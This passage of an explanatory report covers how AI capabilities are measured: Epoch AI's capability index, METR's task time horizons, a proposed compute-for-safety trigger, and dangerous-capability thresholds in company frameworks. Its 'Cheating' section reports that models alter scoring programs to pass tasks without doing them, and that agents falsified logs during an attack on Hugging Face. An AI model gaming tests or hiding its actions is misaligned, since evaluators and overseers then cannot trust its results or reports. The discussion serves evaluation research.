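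Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to publish the questions. Published questions would soon end up in training data. If the questions were kept secret, a developer could not check in advance whether its model was covered, and would find it hard to challenge a grading error like those in SWE-bench Verified.

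## Indices that combine many benchmarks

A capability index combines tests of different difficulty into one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart. It can use tests that are now too easy for the best models to separate older ones, and harder tests that every older model failed to distinguish among the newest. Epoch AI introduced its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 because saturation had made it hard to compare frontier models by any single score.

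### Why models are hard to compare

The table shows some results Epoch AI collected on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), a mock version of the AIME competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

| Model | Index score | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 114 | 54% | No result | No result |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | No result |
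| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | No result | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 150 | No result | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates Falcon-180B from GPT-4 but leaves little room for stronger models to score higher. FrontierMath separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, but older models would probably all have scored close to zero. Falcon-180B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through GPT-4, which shares GSM8K with Falcon-180B and the mock AIME with GPT-5.

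### From test scores to an index

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. Some results come from Epoch AI's own runs, and the rest from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs at least four results to get a score.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded it. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and related them by an S-shaped curve:

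expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a model has an ability of 160 and a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The slope times the difference between ability and difficulty is 1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 190 would score 98%. When scores are close to 100%, large differences in ability hardly change them. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 would score 95%, so a steeper test separates models more sharply but over a narrower range of abilities.

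Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. A program starts with the same values for every model and every test, compares the expected scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the values together until the squared errors are as small as possible. It also applies a small penalty to extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models this way. The program is not given release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

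The curve depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and difficulty would not change any expected score. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has no meaning by itself, and a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

An invented example shows how the method ranks two models that share no test. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

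- Model A scores 50% on an easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty.
- Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above A. It scores 12% on a hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 20 points above B.
- Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. C is therefore 40 points above A.

If B had seen some of the easy test's answers in training, and would otherwise have scored 73%, the true gap between A and C would be only 30 points. Using many linking models reduces this risk, but some links are weak. In Epoch AI's data, five models were tested on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. They scored 82–92% on the first and at most 7% on the second. The curves are nearly flat at those scores, so most of the link between the two tests has to come from other benchmarks.

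Epoch AI estimates uncertainty by refitting the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. It reports a 90% interval for every model except the two that fix the scale.

### Current readings and the trend

The table gives some of the record scores from Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
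| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The last two models are less than a point apart, so their order is uncertain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee later reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

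Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 165.5 for early September, close to GPT-6 Astra's score, and 169 for early December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked for the date at which a bend in the trend fitted best, without sorting models by type. It put the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

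Ho and colleagues tested their own method of this kind on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of faster progress. The fourth, based on WeirdML, did not. WeirdML allows models five attempts at writing code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on these tests has clearly sped up since 2024, but progress on tasks that are harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

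The index also provides another estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues measured how ability rose with training compute within three families of Llama models, then attributed progress beyond that to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. But the estimates varied widely across the three families, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold drop a year.

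### How developers use the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own reports. Its version covers about 300 models and adds many internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal and public tests, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the public ones.

METR used Anthropic's version in November 2026 to assess progress inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

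Outsiders could see the chart but almost none of the underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways. METR's trend line rises 29 points a year, but dprkay found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the plotted data well. Both readings include an acceleration, but they differ in how much of it they imply will continue.

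### A weighted average

The company Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. If such an index gives two tests equal weight, a gain of ten percentage points on either test raises the index by five points, whatever the starting score. On the ECI's curve, with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 60% implies a gain of 4 points of ability, while a rise from 85% to 95% implies 12.

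A weighted average is easier to check, because a model's score depends only on its own results. But the operators must run every model on the same tests and choose the weights. When they replace a saturated test, they have to retest older models or start a new series.

The two methods can give different results. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two performed similarly on the Intelligence Index. The similar totals concealed some large changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, and that it scored 69% on business workflows, compared with Sol's 60%.

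Artificial Analysis also publishes the cost of running its tests, which the ECI leaves out. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. That saving may matter more to a customer, or to an attacker with a small budget, than a few points at the top of the ranking.

### What a single score hides

A single index does not show how a model's ability varies between skills. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Ho and colleagues also found that earlier Claude models did better on software repair, and worse on a test that used images, than their overall ability predicted, while earlier Gemini models did the reverse. A specialised model can get a low overall score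 despite being excellent in its own field.

A single dangerous ability can therefore grow much faster than the general score. OpenAI tested whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. The two models differed by only four points on the general index. Epoch AI's separate index for cybersecurity uses many tests that the general index omits.

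The public index also omits models that only their developers can use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who relied on public scores would have underestimated how capable OpenAI's models were.

Contamination, grading errors and differences in setup still affect the result when tests are combined. Developers may also report only flattering scores, although Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index understates the lead of closed models. The choice of tests also matters, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions.

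A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### A safety trigger at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 19 November 2026, proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the ECI, and more as capabilities grow. Governments could put pressure on companies that refuse.

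The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd derives the 205 points from a comparison with the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion in damage. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused $3–6 billion in damage when the strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a rise of 36 points, from 169 to 205, would multiply it by about 147. Damage of $3–6 billion would become $440–880 billion, a range that includes the damage from Chernobyl.

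On Epoch AI's trend, models would reach the trigger of 205 in mid-2029. The trigger depends on the assumption about danger, which ptd calls "heavily simplified and inaccurate". If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the trigger would be about 187, which the trend reaches in spring 2028. If it doubled every ten points, the trigger would be about 241, which the trend reaches in about 2032.

When Epoch AI launched the index, the figure of five points referred to METR's time horizon, which roughly doubled with each gain of that size. Ho and colleagues' equation gives a similar result. On their original scale, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, which equals 20 points on the index, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, but it covered models from before 2026.

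*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from index scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, or 25 points on ptd's scale. Work inside a company is messier than METR's test tasks, so the comparison does not prove that the conversion from scores to horizons fails on those tasks. But attacks also happen in messy conditions, and ptd needs a conversion that works there.

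Even a correct time horizon would not measure danger. By ptd's rule, the four-point rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra made models 1.7 times as dangerous overall, but that figure is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who needs only the skill at which Astra scored 100%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives another reason to doubt a constant rate: a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large increase in the research work that AI can do. The starting point is also uncertain, because the Binance theft is a single case and the thieves may not have used the strongest public model at the time.

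Unlike a compute threshold, an index trigger would catch a capable model whether its ability came from more training, better algorithms or distillation. But companies would learn a model's score only after training it, and could delay the score by keeping the model away from public tests. The score can also change when the model does not, because Epoch AI refits all models' scores together. This is probably why ptd's score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra is three points above Lee's. Falcon-180B fell from 114 to 112 between two sets of published scores.

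A regulator could prevent such shifts by fixing the list of tests, but models would saturate a fixed list long before reaching 205. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 205 would score 98%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) already report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The level of ability that 205 points represents will therefore depend partly on tests that nobody has written yet.

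## Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. For somebody who doesn't know the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is easier to understand than a score of 166 on it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this figure for leading public models, mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

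### How METR measures a horizon

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

To find out how long each task takes, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. In the original study, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

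METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Next, METR connects the model to a test setup that gives it tools, and adjusts the setup using separate practice tasks. The model attempts each task in the suite six to eight times, within limits on time and tokens. Each attempt is either a success or a failure, so a nearly finished task counts as a failure.

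Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, using the logarithm of human time. METR's formula can take this form:

chance of success / chance of failure = (time horizon / task length)^slope

Suppose a model completes 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At one hour, success is four times as likely as failure, and the horizon is also four times the task length, so the slope is 1. A 16-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so success is a quarter as likely as failure, a success rate of 20%. The same curve predicts 67% at two hours and 33% at eight.

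A program finds the horizon and slope that best match the model's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each model separately, so a model's time horizon, unlike its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't change when METR adds results for another model. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

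### From two seconds to a working week

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025. They tested 12 models released since 2019 on about 170 tasks. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes, a 1,500-fold increase in about six years, or one doubling roughly every seven months.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind these results took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 because models were catching up with it, but acknowledged that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the newest models (METR, 2026).

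Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its horizon on the enlarged suite was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

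On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which uses some much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR estimated, rather than measured, how long people take on most tasks in the new suite, so this result is less certain than the early ones.

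The table compares estimates of the doubling time. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the latest comes from Faisal's account of the November update.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
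| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Progress has been faster than some close observers forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Forty hours is about a working week, though METR measured the horizon on a different set of tasks.

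The original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or around the end of 2027 if it doubled every seven months.

Longer-range forecasts depend on whether time horizons keep growing exponentially. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an AI that could do any human work would have an unlimited horizon, which is a reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially eventually. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about this speed-up moves the predicted date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

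### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR also publishes the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time. The table gives both horizons for three models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's analysis.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
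| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

Someone who needs Opus 4.6 to succeed four times out of five would therefore need to give it tasks about a tenth as long as its headline horizon. Repeating a failed task helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so more attempts would help only with the rest.

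Some of the gap for Opus 4.6 comes from the shape of METR's curve. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and fitting these failures flattens the curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better results.

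The choice of success rate also affects whether progress seems ahead of or behind a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still far below that, although its 50% horizon had already reached half of what Cotra expected for the whole year.

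Even an 80% success rate is much too low for some work. Kwa explains in a note for METR on the method's limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks, because it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

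### Why the measure is wearing out

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 analysis. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR therefore has plenty of data on tasks the model usually completes but little on tasks it usually fails. METR's estimate of the 50% point then depends heavily on the few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

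METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways to see how much these choices matter.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No task counts as longer than eight hours | About 10–11 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans tend to raise the time horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and the true effect could be anything from no change to a 60%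 reduction in these models' horizons.

Only about 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, but excluding them reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Contamination could explain the jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks from the suite, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the 40% drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

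METR also made a mistake in its calculations. Until March 2026, its program included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The change is smaller than the uncertainty METR already reported, but larger than many of the differences between rival models that attract attention. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

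Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same growth rate may represent different amounts of progress at different parts of the scale.

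The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, changed METR's treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that someone failed after hours of work probably takes longer than the successful times suggest.

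This defence works only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks. If so, they would have finished faster than average, and METR would have underestimated both the length of those tasks and recent growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

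### Cheating

A model can also score a success without doing the task. For example, if a task asks for faster code, the model may alter the program that measures the speed. METR looks for suspicious attempts using keyword searches, AI models and manual checks by staff. Several people then review those attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision made an enormous difference. According to Metavert, a METR report of 26 June 2026 gave three estimates of the model's horizon:

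- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves out the attempts with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The two higher ones are also well beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend on extending the curve to task lengths for which METR had no results.

The lowest estimate is the most useful for an employer, who gains nothing from a solution that passes the test without doing the task. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly when it is struggling, the remaining attempts overstate its ability.

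A longer list of tasks would reduce the uncertainty at the top of the scale but wouldn't stop cheating. METR can correct only the cases it finds, and models may hide what they do, as agents did when they falsified their logs during the attack on Hugging Face. For safety, how often a model cheats and whether it conceals this may matter more than its time horizon, a single number of hours that shows neither.

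### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though many people think it means that a model can work by itself for that long. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code on the first attempt.

METR's professionals have the right skills but are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a two-hour task far sooner, so METR expects its human times to be longer than those of people who do similar work every day.

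A model with a long horizon may still fail at some shorter tasks, even in the field where the horizon was measured. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check their results, while most jobs require working with other people towards goals that are harder to define. METR gives these differences as reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. Doubling the horizon also would not double the share of work that AI can do. A model with a longer horizon may need help less often, but its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

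Task length also differs from the total amount of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on the problems at once. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

It is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. People get feedback from managers and colleagues on projects that long, but METR's suite has contained no tasks with repeated human feedback. A model with a three-year horizon might need as much supervision as an employee, or none.

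### Messy work and other fields

Critics object most strongly that success on METR's tasks is too weak a predictor of success in real work. In November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

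A success rate of 46% at that length suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite. Part of the gap, though probably not all of it, may come from whose time is measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so an hour of their time probably represents more work than an hour of a newcomer's.

Naam uses 80% horizons inside companies to argue against horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index. Faisal puts these company horizons at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, roughly tripling the gap between them.

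Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. This could greatly affect an 80% horizon. If a quarter of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for the slower growth, unless their share had increased since June.

METR accepts much of this criticism. Its original paper already reported that models did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa also gives two reasons why the choice of tasks may favour AI. Any task that a program can grade is suitable for reinforcement learning, so developers can train their models on very similar work. Designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't yet do but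 might manage within a year or two, which may make later progress look faster.

Kwa defends the method by arguing that it was meant to find the rate of progress over several years, and that this rate matters more than the exact horizon of any one model. This answers complaints about random error well, but it is a weaker reply to Naam's evidence, which concerns the rate of progress on a different kind of work.

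METR responded to the problem in November by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to what METR calls "borderline above the bar". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed. METR has few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

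Horizons also vary greatly between fields, though METR found similar exponential growth in several. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might thus have a horizon of about two to six minutes for this kind of computer use. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

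Even within software, task length doesn't always predict success. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, uses programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes, but OpenAI found no relationship between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

### Cost, teams and intent

Time horizons made growing autonomy easy to understand. Most people know the difference between a job that takes a minute and one that takes a day, but not what another ten points on a benchmark would mean. The method also puts GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on the same scale, and using time as the unit makes gaps easier to notice. OpenAI's 46% was striking partly because people could compare tasks of two to four hours with METR's results.

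The time horizon doesn't include the cost of running a model. METR gives models a generous allowance of tokens so that a small budget doesn't understate their ability, but a company using the models has to pay for those tokens. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

METR tests one agent system on one task at a time and deliberately excludes work that is easy to divide, though many real projects contain a lot of it. If a developer can split a month-long project into 100 independent jobs of a few hours each, a team of agents might complete it even though a month is beyond any one agent's horizon. A single agent's horizon therefore gives little idea of what a group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face can do.

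A time horizon also doesn't measure what a model tries to do. A developer could make a model less dangerous by training it to refuse to attack software, without changing its horizon.

### How companies and governments use time horizons

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its work should feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. METR prioritizes measuring models when someone will use the results to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Companies also use human working time to describe their progress. Naam took Google's internal figures from the company's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

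OpenAI has used task length to set a goal. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where OpenAI's agents still perform unevenly. The September definition does not include a success rate, so agents could meet it while failing more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. This makes it less informative to the public than a time horizon with a stated success rate.

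The AI laws of the EU, California and New York set no thresholds based on time horizon. The European Commission could still treat a long horizon as evidence of autonomy when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

A legal limit based on time horizons would be hard to apply. Under a law covering every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if METR counted cheating as failure and covered if METR excluded those attempts. Counting cheating as failure would also let a developer avoid the law with a model that cheated more often. A regulator could not say with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above the limit, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

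## Thresholds set by dangerous-capability tests

Companies set separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, because a time horizon or a general index doesn't measure them. Anthropic published its first safety framework with such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI did so in December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

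### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the process works for biological weapons. OpenAI starts with a threat scenario, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and asks what normally stops people from carrying it out. It thinks one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

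A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Testing this directly would mean helping people make weapons, so OpenAI uses four sets of questions as proxies and compares the model's scores with human experts' scores.

| Test | Questions | Level that signals concern | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
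| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

For three of the tests, the threshold for concern is roughly the score that only one expert in five exceeds. For the test of unwritten knowledge, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

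OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about biology, and a refusal hides what a model knows, so the company calculates an upper bound on a model's score by counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. On the test of unwritten knowledge, counting 16 of Astra's 60 answers this way raised its score from well below the level of concern to above it.

Astra's upper bound exceeded the level on three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company is considering retiring two of those three tests because models may have saturated them.

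People make the final judgement on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says some tests can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. If the company can't rule a threshold out, it may treat the model as having crossed it. The safeguards for High capability in biology include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous answers and banning users. OpenAI worries less about one harmful answer getting through, because it expects a novice to need repeated help.

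OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. In the tests for it, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. In one test, Astra's best score for predicting how changes to a human protein affect the protein's function was 0.40. OpenAI had set the level of concern at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls that figure preliminary.

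Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical biology. OpenAI is retiring an older test, partly because some early versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting that each question had exactly one right answer.

### Three companies' thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's governance framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The biological thresholds include chemical weapons, and Google's also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

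| Company | Biological harm | Cyber harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known kinds of weapon; higher threshold: can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No threshold in this policy |
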